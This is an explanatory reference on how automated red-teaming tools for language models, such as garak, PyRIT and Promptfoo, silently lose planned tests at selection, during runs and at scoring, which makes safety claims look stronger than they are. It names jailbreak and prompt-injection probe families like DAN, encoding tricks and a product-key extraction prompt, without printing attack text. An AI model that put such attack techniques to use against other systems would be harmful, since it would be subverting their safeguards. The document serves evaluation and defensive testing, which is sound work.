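# Silent coverage loss in AI red-teaming tools and its effect on safety claims

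## What a red-teaming tool runs and where tests can disappear

Red-teaming an AI system means attacking it to find out where it fails. The practice came from the military, through computer security. Human red-teamers try whatever they think might work. In automated red-teaming, software does the repetitive work. It sends prepared attacks to a model, or to an application that runs on one, collects the replies and works out how many attacks succeeded. Typical attacks are jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) and prompt injections (text that gets a model to disregard its earlier instructions).

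Developers are the most direct users. Aracan (2026), for example, wrote *Red team your AI model with garak* for a team that has just shipped an internal chatbot. Buyers and auditors tend to get the results secondhand. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) advises buyers to check that a tool sorts its results under a framework their auditors know, such as the lists of top risks from OWASP, a nonprofit for software security. The tests in NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* carry tags for those lists and for the EU's AI Act, so a company can pick tests to suit a regulator. Governments run evaluations too. According to *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, the UK AI Security Institute uses its own toolkit for many of its tests of the most advanced models. AI companies publish aggregate scores, which CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology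 at Georgetown University, describes as a main feature of most red-teaming reports, citing OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5 as an example. Most of these readers see only a percentage or a list of findings, and assume that the tests behind it took place.

### One run of garak

garak is a free command-line scanner, now at version 0.18.0, with more than 190 kinds of test. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, modelled it on Nmap, a program that discovers the machines on a network by sending them packets and analysing what comes back.

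The user starts a run by naming the target, which is the model or application under test, on the command line. The user can also name the probes to run, which are parts of the tool that each send one family of attack prompts. One of NVIDIA's examples runs the "encoding" probes, which disguise an instruction in a character encoding, against OpenAI's gpt-5-nano.

garak then opens a connection to the target and hands control to the harness, the part that runs the probes, passes the responses to detectors and collects the results. In the default mode, "probewise" in the garak documentation, the harness loads each probe and reads from it which detectors to use. The list of detectors therefore comes from the probe, and a probe that fails to load takes its detectors with it.

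The tool then sends the prompts to the model, though optional components can first paraphrase them or convert them to lower case. An attempt is one prompt paired with one response. garak collects five responses to each prompt by default, so a probe with 100 prompts produces 500 attempts.

A detector checks whether a response shows the failure that the probe tests for. Some detectors are crude. The one for "DAN" ("do anything now") jailbreaks searches the response for strings such as "Developer Mode". Another checks whether each software package the target recommended exists in a public repository. For toxicity, garak uses a trained classifier. A hit is an attempt that a detector scores as a successful attack.

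The evaluator runs last, counting the hits and printing a row for each pair of probe and detector. A 2023 sample run in garak's *Reading the results* tests GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with a profanity probe. The probe drew 20 responses, and several keyword detectors checked the same 20. The detector for profanity with animal references found nothing, and its row reads PASS, 20 out of 20. The one for profanity about mental disability flagged three responses, and its row reads FAIL, with a failure rate of 15%.

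The run produces three files: a full log, a hit log that contains only the successful attacks, and a summary page for people to read. Each attempt in the full log has a status code, according to garak's *Reporting*. A code of 0 means garak has not sent the prompt, 1 means a response has arrived but has not been evaluated, and 2 means the evaluation is complete.

Other tools divide the work in similar ways under different names. Microsoft's *PyRIT*, now at version 1.2.1, combines a command-line scanner and a graphical interface with a Python framework for building custom attacks. Promptfoo, now owned by OpenAI, evaluates and attacks applications that use language models. Agent Security Index listed 0.125.1 as Promptfoo's latest release on November 9, 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is a general framework for evaluating language models, and the same listing gave its version as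 0.3.288.

### The attack success rate

The headline number of most runs is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = hits ÷ attempts counted in the denominator

In the GPT-2 example, that is 3 ÷ 20, or 15%. Tools differ in what they count. garak divides by only the responses that a detector could score. 0DIN's *Reports* instead defines the rate for the company's scanner as the percentage of probes that succeeded. garak also offers hit@k, the share of prompts that breach the target at least once in k tries. If each of five prompts works on one reply out of five, the ordinary rate is 20% and hit@5 is 100%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on rates that are not comparable.

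Even a careful publication can leave it unclear how many replies were scored. Derczynski and colleagues tested an attack model, a small language model that converses with a target and tries to provoke toxic replies, on seven other models. They reported rates from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B, an open model from Meta. The table caption gives twenty dialogues of five exchanges per target, while the body of the paper gives ten. Twenty dialogues would produce a hundred replies, and scoring each once can only yield whole percentages, but five of the seven rates are not whole. The reason may well be harmless, such as several replies per exchange, but the table has no counts, so readers can't use it to work out how many replies were scored.

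The rate also contains no trace of tests that stayed out of the denominator altogether, and their absence can push it up or down.

### Five sets of tests

Between the plan and the published result a test passes through five sets, and each can be smaller than the one before.

- **Planned** tests are those the team decided to run.
- **Selected** tests are those the tool loads for the run.
- **Sent** tests are those whose prompts reach the target.
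- **Scored** tests are those whose responses get a detector's verdict.
- **Reported** tests are those whose outcomes appear in the result that a reader sees.

Take an invented plan of 20 probes for a customer-service chatbot:

| Set | Probes left | What happened to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | 20 | |
| Selected | 18 | The configuration misspelt one name, and the tool skipped another probe because its developers had marked it inactive |
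| Sent | 16 | One probe crashed for want of a Python package, and the run hit its time limit before another began |
| Scored | 14 | One probe's detector failed to load, and another probe drew only empty responses, which its detector could not score |
| Reported | 13 | The dashboard dropped a probe that fitted none of its categories |

Coverage is the number of scored tests divided by the number of planned tests, here 14 ÷ 20, or 70%. The fraction uses scored tests rather than reported ones because the probe missing from the dashboard still has a verdict in the log, while the other six missing tests have no verdict at all.

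The sets can contain single attempts instead of whole probes, and the choice of unit changes the coverage figure. Suppose each of the 20 probes was meant to make 100 attempts, and two of the 14 scored probes lost half of theirs to failed requests. Coverage is still 70% when counted in probes, but it falls to 1,300 ÷ 2,000, or 65%, when counted in attempts. Counting by probe would treat a probe as complete even if only one in a hundred of its prompts got a score.

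garak's status codes follow part of this path. A code of 0 at the end of a run marks an attempt that garak prepared and never sent, and a code of 1 marks one that it sent and never scored. No code exists for a probe that dropped out at selection, since a probe that never loads creates no attempts for a code to describe. The plan itself usually sits somewhere else, in a document or in an engineer's head. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) divides a red-team exercise into eight phases, with planning first and reporting seventh, and a scanner run occupies only some of the ground between. Anyone who wants to compare the two ends needs a record that holds both, such as a run manifest, a machine-readable account of what a team planned and what became of each test.

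Silent coverage loss is a gap between the planned and the scored tests that readers cannot see in the result. Many gaps are disclosed. Derczynski and colleagues noted beside their toxicity table that they could not get full results from Cohere, a model provider, because its interface rejected the toxic prompts. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, includes a similar disclosure in its reports. In an example from its *Reading the report*, one of six attacks ends in an error, and the headline reads "3 of 5 attacks breached (60.0%, 1 errored excluded)", so the reader can see that coverage fell to five sixths. If the chatbot report above opened with "6 of 20 planned probes produced no score", its coverage would still be 70%, but the loss would not be silent.

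### Attacks nobody wrote and detectors that misjudge

Two other weaknesses of red-teaming tools can look like coverage loss from a distance.

No red-teaming tool contains every attack. Derczynski and colleagues write that the vulnerabilities of language models form an open class, and that nobody can list them all even for a single model. At the time of the paper, garak's probes were in English only, and the tool did not address problems in the wider system, such as weak access controls. But an attack that nobody has written was never in the test plan, so it cannot go missing from it. The chatbot team could score all 20 of its probes, reach 100% coverage, and still have a chatbot that is vulnerable to an attack outside those 20.

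A detector can also run and give the wrong answer. A search for "Developer Mode" will miss a jailbroken reply that never uses the phrase. Derczynski and colleagues write that keyword detectors catch a single known issue and do not generalise, and that measuring a detector's accuracy may require people to label responses again for each model. CSET examined 23 red-teaming resources and found that more than half of the evaluation tools used another AI model as the judge, but the documentation did not discuss how reliable these judges were. Misjudged responses are a serious problem, possibly a larger one than missing tests, but they still receive a verdict and count as scored, unlike responses whose detector never loaded.

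The remedies also differ. Researchers develop new attacks, and teams improve detectors by checking their verdicts against human labels. To find a lost test, a team only needs to compare the list of tests it meant to run with the list of tests that produced scores, provided that someone kept both. This reference covers silent coverage loss, in which a team meant to run an existing test but got no score from it.

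### Why a missing test looks like a passed one

Security tools exist to produce findings, and a test that the target passes produces none. Neither does a test that never ran.

In some software, a test that never ran looks exactly like a test the target passed. DefectDojo, a tracker in which security teams keep their open vulnerabilities, can import results from garak. According to DefectDojo's *Garak (LLM vulnerability scanner)*, users should upload the hit log and not the full report. The hit log contains only successful attacks. Suppose that the target resisted all 500 attempts of one probe, and that a second probe crashed before its first prompt. Neither probe would appear in the tracker, so a manager couldn't tell the two outcomes apart without going back to the original files.

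In Strands Agents, each attack result has a field named "passed", which is always true if the attack ended in an error. A team that writes its own script and counts the passes will therefore record a crashed test as a successful defence. According to the documentation, programmers should instead read the "state" field, which distinguishes an error from a successful defence. The printed report handles errors properly, as the example above shows.

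garak's summaries are less misleading than that, because a probe that ran and passed gets a row of its own, with its counts. The crashed probe gets no row. To notice, a reader has to know which rows to expect, and with more than 190 probes to choose from few people outside the team will. garak does print its queue of probes at the start of a run, but on the operator's screen, where a buyer or an auditor will not be looking. Error messages go to a separate file, garak.log, which continues from one run to the next.

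Derczynski and colleagues built garak for exploration, and they write that treating its results as a benchmark would be pointless because every user configures it differently. A search for problems can be useful without being complete, since a team that finds a working jailbreak has learnt something true even if half of its planned tests never ran. But missing tests are a problem for a team that found nothing and wants to tell a customer so. CSET classifies garak as a typical benchmark-style tool, which is probably closer to how people use it. In the chatbot example, a clean report would be evidence about only the 13 probes that appear in it, but the customer would very likely assume it covered all 20.

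## Tests lost at selection: typos, inactive probes and filters

The chatbot team in the invented example lost two of its 20 planned probes at selection, the stage where a tool turns the user's request into a list of tests to load. One had a misspelt name, and the other was inactive, meaning the tool's developers had left it out of default scans.

### From a request to a list of probes

garak users write the request as a "spec". The option is new: garak's command line did not have it in May 2026. By October the developers had deprecated three older options in favour of it: one for probe names, one for tags and one for buffs, the components that alter prompts before garak sends them. This example comes from the October version of garak's command-line reference:

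`probes.dan,-probes.dan.DanInTheWild,tag:owasp:llm01`

The string selects a module of DAN jailbreaks (a module is a file of related probes), excludes one of its probes, and keeps only those tagged with prompt injection, the first risk on OWASP's list. Users can also put the spec in a configuration file, as separate lists of what to include and exclude.

garak first parses the request. According to garak's *run.spec selection grammar*, both forms become the same internal object, a list of selectors that each include or exclude something. The parser rejects spaces between selectors but tolerates blank ones, which could matter to anyone who builds the string in a script. Suppose a script joins "probes.dan," to a variable that should hold three more probes, and the variable is empty. garak receives a valid request for the DAN module alone, with no misspelt name in it to catch.

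garak then matches each selector against a registry of its plugins, the interchangeable parts that include probes and detectors. According to garak's *plugins*, the software builds the registry by importing each module and collecting the classes inside. A selector with a class name, such as probes.dan.Dan_11_0, matches one probe. A selector with only a module name matches the active probes in that module.

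garak then applies any filters for tag and tier (a ranking of probes by importance) and produces a result called a Resolution. Its "selected" field holds the full names of the probes to load. Three other fields hold what went wrong:

| Field | When garak fills it | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| rejected | A selector matches nothing in the registry | Correct the spelling, or check the installed version |
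| inactive | A module exists, but all its probes are off by default | Name the wanted probes by class |
| empty_reason | The whole spec yields no probes | Check how the selectors and filters combine |

Counting the entries in a probe spec is a poor way to check that garak loaded the right probes. One module name can expand into a dozen probes, and garak merges duplicates, so a spec with 20 entries might correctly load 19 probes or 60. If the spec is missing, garak selects every active probe. A user who wants no probes has to write "none".

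### One typo in a list of five

Take a team that wants five probes and writes this spec, broken over lines here for legibility:

```
probes.dan.Dan_11_0,
probes.encoding.InjectROT13,
probes.goodside.Tag,
probes.grandma.Win10,
probes.lmrc.SlurUseage
```

The last name should end in "SlurUsage". Four names go into the selected field and one into the rejected field.

The `--skip_unknown` option determines what garak does next. Garak's command-line reference says it will "allow skip of unknown probes, detectors, or buffs". In garak's *run.spec resolution*, the matching parameter of the selection function defaults to false. Without the option, garak therefore probably refuses to start if it finds an unknown name, though neither page describes this. If so, a typo would delay the team by a few minutes.

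With the option on, garak can run four of the five probes, so coverage is 80% and the slur probe gets no row in the results. An operator who turns the option on to get past an unavailable buff also lets garak continue without unavailable probes and detectors, which the operator may not intend. If the option stays in a script, it will also apply to typos that colleagues make months later.

garak handles a missing API key more strictly. According to its *Getting Started*, if the target needs a key and the user hasn't set one, garak stops the scan and reports the name of the missing variable. A later section discusses whether an unknown test name should always get the same response.

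The number of tests lost depends on where the typo falls. Typing "probes.latentinjecton", with an "i" missing, would drop a whole module of prompt-injection probes, even though it is only one unknown selector. If the run goes ahead with a typo in an exclusion, it includes the probe that the team wanted to leave out.

Operators can check a spec before a run by adding `--list_probes`, which makes garak print the probes that match it. The output includes no warning about the missing slur probe, but an operator who compares the list with the plan will see four names instead of five.

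### Unknown names and inactive modules

An unknown name and a fully inactive module both produce no probes, and a simpler tool might report both as "not found". For an inactive module, that message would mislead the user into looking for a typo that isn't there or reinstalling a version that was already correct. The remedy is to name the probes one by one. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* confirms that an inactive probe still runs if the user gives its class name. The documentation of the Resolution object explicitly distinguishes the two cases and cites issue 830 in the project's tracker.

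garak's own instructions can lead a user into this situation. The sample code in garak's *Writing a Probe* sets a new probe to inactive. NVIDIA's project page, meanwhile, suggests testing a new probe with a command that selects its module and not its class. An author who copied the sample and then ran that command would be asking for a module whose only probe is off. Under the current rules garak should classify the module as inactive, and a message to that effect would save the author from hunting for a bug in working code. The command in *Writing a Probe* itself uses the full class name and avoids the problem.

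A partly inactive module is harder to notice. If a module contains ten probes and three are off by default, selecting the module loads only seven. The selector is valid, so it isn't rejected, and the module still has active probes, so it doesn't count as inactive. The software treats the request as successful and leaves all three problem fields empty, but a team that planned to run the whole module has lost 30% of the probes. This kind of loss is probably more common than a skipped typo, since it needs no mistake in the spec and no special option.

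The word "all" carries the same risk in NeMo Auditor, a component of NVIDIA's NeMo platform that runs garak scans from stored configurations. NVIDIA's *Selecting Probes* defines the setting "all" as "every probe in the garak library" and a category name as every probe in that category. *Getting Started* likewise states that the default scan runs all the probes. However, garak's configuration guide states that a module name selects only active probes, and NVIDIA's project page limits the default scan to active probes too. NeMo Auditor runs an installed copy of garak, so these limits very likely apply there as well. A team that copied "every probe in the garak library" into its test plan would be planning tests that the scan would not run.

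It makes sense to keep default scans small because each probe takes inference time and money whenever users run it, as garak's maintainers point out in their guide for probe authors. The only problem is that "all" suggests the scan is complete. Running `--list_probes` without a filter shows what "all" leaves out by marking the inactive probes with a sleeping symbol.

### Filters that remove more than expected

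A filter is meant to narrow a selection, but users can misjudge how it combines with the rest of the request. In NeMo Auditor, a list of tags keeps only the selected probes that have at least one of those tags. NVIDIA warns in its guide that this is an intersection, not a union.

Suppose the team corrects the typo in its five-probe list and then adds the tag for prompt injection, hoping to run those five probes plus everything else on that subject. The tag acts as a filter, so it can only remove probes. One it could remove is grandma.Win10, which tries to get a Windows 10 product key from the target. In a printout from version 0.10.0 in garak's configuration guide, this probe has the tag owasp:llm06 but not owasp:llm01, the tag for prompt injection, so with those tags the filter would remove it. garak's newer syntax makes this mistake easy because it puts names and filters side by side in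 one comma-separated string.

Garak also matches tags by prefix, so a typo can select the wrong tests instead of none. If a user types "owasp:llm1" instead of "owasp:llm01", the filter matches "owasp:llm10", a different risk on the OWASP list. If any probes carry that tag, the scan would run normally but test for the wrong risk.

The tier filter is cumulative, so "tier:2" selects tiers 1 and 2. garak puts problems of general concern in tier 1. Tier 2 includes malwaregen, which asks the target to write malware, and leakreplay, which checks whether it repeats copyrighted text. File-format tests are in tier 3 because they matter only to people who have the model files on their own system. NVIDIA's guide recommends tiers for picking "a small representative sample", but a sample chosen by general importance can't represent the tests that matter only in particular settings. A company whose coding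 assistant writes and executes programs might care more about malwaregen than anything in tier 1, but "tier:1" would leave it out.

garak has a further filter for what it calls intents, the behaviours that an attack tries to elicit. Most probes have one fixed intent. An intent probe instead applies one technique to many, for example by wrapping each request in a story about a dead relative who used to recite such things at bedtime. The intents fall into four branches: Chat, Tasks, Meta and Safety. If the user names none, garak uses only the Safety branch. Getting the target to disregard its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) has the code T009ignore, which belongs to Tasks, so an intent probe on default settings wouldn't try it.

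Intent codes can be misspelt too, and garak's own guide appears to contain an example. Its page on these scans, a feature labelled experimental as of July 2026, lists an intent for obtaining software product keys as S003productkeys, but the sample command that includes a target has S003productkey, without the final "s". Both fit the required pattern of a letter, three digits and a lower-case suffix, so a format check alone would pass either. garak also compares codes with its list of known intents, but the page doesn't explain what happens when a code is missing from that list. garak might report an error, but if it merely dropped the code, the selected probe could load and be left with no intents. In that case, according to *Writing a Probe*, the probe sends no prompts and the run proceeds.

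### Fast configurations and prompt caps

Ready-made configurations can reduce a scan further. The garak configuration guide describes the bundled "fast" configuration as a selection of light probes without the extended detectors. A team that loads this file to try out a new setup skips the other tests on purpose, but it loses coverage if the file is still in use for what the team later calls a full garak scan.

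A configuration file the operator didn't write can also reduce the number of probes selected. garak reads settings from the command line first, then from a configuration file the user names, then from a site file on the machine, and then from its built-in defaults. An administrator could put a tag filter in the site file to keep everyday scans short. The same command would then select fewer probes on that machine than on a colleague's, unless the operator overrode the filter.

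Even a probe that passes every filter may not use all its prompts. Some garak probes adjust how many prompts they generate, and the configuration guide gives a preferred limit of 256 for each of these probes. The limit is "soft", so a probe may exceed it. If an attack has 2,000 possible prompts, a probe that keeps to the limit sends 256 of them, or 12.8%. At five responses per prompt, the result row shows a total of 1,280, which looks thorough but leaves out the 1,744 prompts that were never sent.

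Whether this is coverage loss depends on the test plan. The test is complete if the plan names the probe and accepts garak's defaults, but coverage for that probe is only 12.8% if the plan requires all 2,000 prompts. The cap is sensible because prompts from one template can be very similar and each costs money. *Writing a Probe* treats 30 varied prompts as a reasonable minimum for a new probe, so 256 is still a substantial number.

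### Misspelt settings

A misspelt value, such as a wrong probe name, usually removes the test it was meant to select. A user can also misspell the name of a setting, which leaves the default in force if nothing catches the error. In garak, `generations: 20` asks for 20 responses to each prompt. If the user wrote `generation: 20` and nothing caught it, garak would use the default of five. Each probe would make a quarter of the intended attempts, but every planned probe would still appear in the report. Some defaults are wider than what the user wanted. Misspelling the setting that limits a scan to two probes could start a scan of every active probe, though the team would probably notice the longer running time.

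NeMo Auditor catches some of these errors by checking each configuration against a schema, a formal description of the permitted fields, before storing it. According to NVIDIA's *Configuration Schema*, the block for system settings, such as verbosity and parallel requests, rejects unknown fields. NVIDIA describes this rule only for that block. Two other blocks hold the settings that determine the tests, including the number of responses (`generations`), the tag filter and the choice of probes. The schema is built with Pydantic, a Python library that ignores unknown fields unless a developer forbids them. If the other blocks keep this default, NeMo Auditor would drop a misspelt `generations` without an error.

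The schema does not catch a misspelt probe name. It requires at least one response per prompt and a detection threshold between 0 and 1, but it defines the choice of probes as a plain string and lists no check on its contents, so it accepts "latentinjecton" as well as "latentinjection". The error can surface only when garak tries to resolve the name. This is consistent with NVIDIA's advice for an unknown probe, which is to check whether the installed version of garak has it.

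garak's guide to its own configuration files doesn't mention any check for unknown keys. It does explain how plugins get their settings: each plugin declares its parameters, and garak fills them from the configuration or, failing that, from the defaults. A key that matches no declared parameter would presumably have no effect. The encoding module, for example, has a setting called `payloads`. A user who listed extra payloads under `payload` might well get a scan with the default ones. The command `--list_config` prints the active configuration without starting a scan, so the user can at least confirm that an important value has arrived.

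Even a correctly spelled setting may not do what its documentation says. Both garak and NeMo Auditor have a `lite` setting, which is on by default. According to NVIDIA's schema, `lite` limits the scan to fast probe variants, and turning it off adds slower, more thorough ones. According to garak's configuration guide, it only controls whether garak displays a caution that the results might not be very thorough. NVIDIA presents the setting as one of garak's own, so garak's description is more likely to be right. A team that turned `lite` off for its final audit might therefore run the same probes as before and no longer see the caution.

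## Tests lost during the run: failed requests, timeouts and missing dependencies

A probe that loads correctly can still produce nothing to score. In *Validity of Scan Reports Despite Logged Errors*, posted on Microsoft's support forum in November, Karuppiah (2025) asked whether a finished report was valid if the log contained errors. Karuppiah had run two scans with Microsoft's Red Team SDK, a programming kit for attacking AI models. A forum moderator answered that the report was not valid. Requests in every risk category had failed with HTTP 404 errors, which servers return when they can't find what a request asks for, because the Azure cloud project was unavailable. The prompts had never reached the target, but the report gave an attack success rate of zero for every test.

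One support question can't show how often this happens.

A tool can count an attempt without a usable response as safe, count it as a hit, or exclude it from the attack success rate. If a probe makes 100 attempts, of which 10 are hits and 20 return no usable response, the attack success rate is 10%, 30% or 12.5%, respectively.

### Rate limits, timeouts and rejected keys

Model providers limit how many requests a customer can send in a given time, and a scanner with thousands of prompts can easily reach the limit. Scanners usually wait and try again. According to Microsoft's *Resiliency and Retry*, PyRIT makes up to ten attempts by default, with pauses that grow from 5 seconds to a maximum of 220. It does the same if the target returns an empty response. According to *Error Signals*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, the script that connects the company's scanner to a target can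 report a rate limit and specify how many seconds to wait.

Timeouts also lead to retries. In an example from garak's configuration guide, the scanner waits 60 seconds for a web service to respond, then backs off and tries again. A short time limit will tend to lose the attacks that were working, because a refusal is often only a sentence or two, while detailed harmful instructions take longer to generate.

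Retrying a request does little good if the target rejects the user's key. PyRIT doesn't retry individual requests that fail authentication. Palo Alto Networks' scanner discards its stored credentials and retries once, which should help if a token expired during the run. garak checks for a missing key, but that check probably wouldn't catch an expired one.

A missing key could have a worse effect in a garak-based scan for OpenShift AI, Red Hat's platform for running AI models. Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment* explains that the software looks first for a key for the specific model, then for a general key, and finally uses the placeholder "DUMMY". The placeholder is convenient because many models on private servers need no key. A server that does need one would presumably answer each request with an authentication error. According to the same documentation, whenever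 the target returns an HTTP error code, the software skips the judge model and marks the prompt as "rejected", the category also used for explicit refusals. Unless something else stops the run, forgetting the key would therefore produce an attack success rate of 0%.

The rule does less damage when an outage is short. Red Hat's assessment applies a series of attack strategies and tries each one only on the prompts that the target has resisted so far. A prompt that hits an error in the first round is therefore tried again in the second. But if the error occurs under the one strategy that would have worked, the prompt is counted as safe.

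### What the tools record

According to garak's reference for developers, the component that connects to the target can return None, Python's value for "nothing", if the underlying system failed beyond recovery. If a tool converted None to an empty string, a detector that searches for "Developer Mode" would find no match and report a pass. Other detectors report a hit if they find no refusal, so they would count the same failed request as a successful attack.

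garak avoids this by keeping the None. jmartin-tech (2025), in *update detectors to reflect immutable attempt prompt*, changed the detectors so that they return None for a missing output, and also for a message object that has no text. The project adopted the change on October 28, 2025. garak counts these results as "nones" in the full log, so a reader can see how many responses the attack success rate leaves out. In a scan that sorts results by intent, an intent with no scoreable responses appears as 0 out of 0, with the number of nones beside it. The hit@k figures also come with a count of eligible prompts, since garak excludes any prompt with fewer than k scoreable responses.

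An empty string is a different value from None, and a detector may still score it. Settings can easily cause empty replies. garak limits each response to 150 tokens (words or parts of words) by default, and a reasoning model can use them all on thinking before it begins to answer. *Empty Output*, a help page from the red-teaming vendor Mindgard, warns that empty responses may lead to misclassification.

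In May 2026, Microsoft's code for PyRIT defined three attack outcomes: success, failure and undetermined. DefectDojo's guide to importing PyRIT results lists a fourth, "error", for attacks that a rate limit or timeout prevented from finishing. DefectDojo discards failures, because the target refused, but imports errors as findings of the lowest severity. A manager using DefectDojo can therefore see that a PyRIT attack timed out, but can't see this for a garak probe imported from the hit log. Even with the separate outcome, it's still unclear whether PyRIT includes errors in the denominator of its own success rate. Microsoft is clearer about RAMPART, another of its testing frameworks, which excludes errors from the total when it calculates the share of unsafe results.

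Promptfoo records a failed request as a provider error and skips the assertions, its term for checks on a response, according to Promptfoo's *Guardrails*. It keeps errors separate from pass and fail scores. In its instructions for coding agents, Promptfoo asks the agent to report the numbers of successes, failures and errors along with the attack success rate. The rate is apparently failures divided by successes plus failures, where a "failure" is a test in which the attack worked. The instructions also include a command that reruns only the tests with errors, so a team can recover them without rerunning the whole suite.

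| Tool | Record of a failed request | Treatment in the attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| garak | None, with a count in the full log | Dropped |
| PyRIT | "Error" in the newer list of outcomes | Unclear |
| RAMPART | Error | Dropped |
| Promptfoo | Provider error, with no checks run | Apparently dropped |
| Red Hat's assessment | "Rejected", for HTTP error codes | Counted as safe |

Dropping errors is common in commercial products too. Palo Alto Networks calculates the attack success rate only from attacks that got a valid response, and offers an error log alongside the report. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* instead gives a formula that divides successful attacks by all adversarial attempts. Applied literally, it leaves failed requests in the denominator, where they count as safe. Inspect can also score the partial work of a sample that hit an error and count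 the result, if the user turns on an option described in UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*.

None of the tools in the table counts every failed request as a hit. Promptfoo comes closest with an optional check called `not-guardrails`, which passes only if the target reports that a guardrail (a filter or similar safety control) flagged the exchange. A response without guardrail data fails the check, as if the attack had got through. The opposite check, `guardrails`, is for harmless prompts that should go through, and it passes when the data is missing. A mistaken failure is easier to catch than a mistaken pass, because a team will probably investigate only the failure.

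### Blocks by a content filter

Cloud providers often run content filters around a model. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service checks both the user's prompt and the model's output. If either exceeds the severity threshold for a category such as violence, the service blocks the request and returns an error that names the category. A scanner that doesn't recognise this error will handle it like any other failed request.

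A block is a valid test result if the target is the whole application, because the chatbot's customers will be behind the same filter and the attack would fail there too. But if the filter blocks a prompt, the model never receives it, so the result is not evidence about the model. Suppose the filter stops 60 of 100 jailbreaks and the model refuses the other 40. The application has resisted all 100 attacks but the model only 40, probably the ones the filter rated least harmful. Azure customers can configure their filters, so a company that uses the same model with looser settings has evidence from only those 40 attacks.

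If the filter blocks the output, the model may well have complied with the attack. The application resisted the attack only because the filter caught what the model wrote, so it would be wrong to record this as a refusal by the model.

PyRIT's refusal scorer doesn't distinguish between a refusal by the model and a response fully blocked by a filter. According to Microsoft's *True/False Scorers*, it classifies a fully blocked response as a refusal without using a judge model, while a partly blocked response still has some content and goes to the judge as usual. Microsoft's reason is that the "blocked" label identifies a refusal reliably and with no extra work. That is reasonable for a claim about the application, but a team making a claim about the model should count blocked responses separately or test the model with the filter off.

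Promptfoo handles blocked prompts differently depending on the provider. If Azure's filter blocks a prompt sent through its chat interface, Promptfoo converts the error into a guardrail signal that its checks can use. If Google AI Studio blocks a request and returns no candidate response, Promptfoo records a provider error and runs no checks. A team that sends the same 100 attacks to both services could therefore get scores for all the blocked prompts on Azure and none of them on Google. The two rates would then have different denominators, even if both filters blocked the same prompts.

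Promptfoo also has a setting for red-team runs that passes the whole test whenever the target reports a guardrail flag, whatever the other checks found. The setting is meant to stop blocked attacks from being reported as vulnerabilities. However, Promptfoo warns that many guardrails raise a flag but still deliver the unsafe response. With such a guardrail, the setting would record a successful attack as a pass.

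Palo Alto Networks' scanner signals filtered responses separately from rate limits and authentication errors. This seems the best approach, since readers can then decide whether to count filtered responses in the rate.

Filters can also interfere with the models that help run the test. The judge has to read the same harmful text as the target, and DataRobot notes that its own gateway's filter sometimes rejects the judge's request. DataRobot marks these cases inconclusive because the failure is on the judge's side. The model that writes the attacks can also refuse to play an attacker. Strands Agents treats this as an error unless the messages already sent had produced a breach. If every attack in a run ends in an error, it reports the run's result as "ERROR". That rule would have made Karuppiah's scan easier to interpret.

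### Missing packages, model files and input types

Some probes need software that garak doesn't install by default. Each plugin can declare the extra Python packages it imports, and it also declares its modality, meaning the kinds of input and output it supports, such as text, images or audio. garak's configuration guide doesn't cover what happens if a package is missing or if a probe needs an input type that the target doesn't support. A probe that never starts, for whatever reason, gets no row in the results.

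Dropping an image attack is sensible if the chatbot accepts only text, and the team should remove it from the plan. But the connection's declaration of what the chatbot accepts can be wrong. The base class for garak's connections to targets declares text as the only input and output. If a developer writes a connection to a chatbot that also reads images and forgets to change this default, garak drops the image attacks, even though users could still upload malicious images to the real product.

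A missing model file affects Red Hat's assessment, a preview feature that the company doesn't recommend for production. One of its strategies translates each prompt into another language, Mandarin Chinese by default, and translates the reply back into English for the judge. This tests whether the target's safety controls depend on the language of the request. The strategy downloads two translation models, one for each direction, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face during the run, so it can't get them on a cluster without internet access.

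Red Hat says users of such clusters can either download the models elsewhere and upload them to the cluster's storage, or disable the translation strategy, in which case "the assessment runs the remaining strategies without translation". To disable it, users switch off the translation service in the job request and list the probes they want. Red Hat's sample for skipping translation has five probes, compared with six in the standard configuration.

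Skipping translation is therefore the user's choice. The documentation describes no automatic fallback and doesn't explain what happens to the run if the user neither sets up translation nor skips it. Red Hat warns users to skip translation only if they don't need to know whether the safety controls depend on language.

People who see only the final report may not get that warning. The report breaks down the results by strategy, so a reader who knows the standard list could notice that translation is absent, but the documentation doesn't mention any notice of this. The headline rate is the percentage of prompts that succeeded under any strategy, so a prompt that would have worked only in Chinese counts as safe and stays in the total. An omission disclosed to the operator can become silent coverage loss when the operator passes the percentage on to a customer who doesn't know about it.

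### Runs cut short

A run can also end before all its tests have started, because it reaches a time limit, crashes or is stopped by an operator who needs the machine. Red Hat's assessment has no time limit by default, though users can set one. garak adds a result to its log each time a probe-detector pair finishes. If a run stops partway through a probe, the log will contain some of that probe's attempts but no result for it, and nothing from the probes that hadn't started.

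PyRIT can resume an interrupted run. In Microsoft's example, a network timeout stops a scenario (a planned series of attacks) at the 61st of 100 objectives. The first 60 results are already in PyRIT's memory, so a retry runs only the remaining 40. By default, however, PyRIT does not retry a whole scenario. The user has to start it again, either in the same session or later with its saved identifier, using a configuration that matches the original. If nobody does, the 60 stored results look like any other results, and a script that computes a rate from them will produce a plausible number. The missing 40 could include whole types of attack, because PyRIT runs its attacks in sequence.

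Palo Alto Networks' *Partial Scan Reports* gives users more of this information. It distinguishes scans that are in progress, failed, partially complete and complete. A scan counts as partially complete if the share of attacks the target responded to meets a threshold set by the user. A complete scan is one "without significant errors", which seems to allow for minor ones. The threshold limits how many responses can be missing but not which ones, so with a threshold of 90%, a scan could count as partially complete even if the missing 10% included every test for prompt injection.

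## Responses that are never properly scored: missing and mismatched detectors

A response that arrives intact still needs a detector that can recognise the failure the probe was designed to cause. Without one, the team learns nothing from the response. The wrong detector can be more misleading than none, because the report then shows a score.

### How garak pairs probes with detectors

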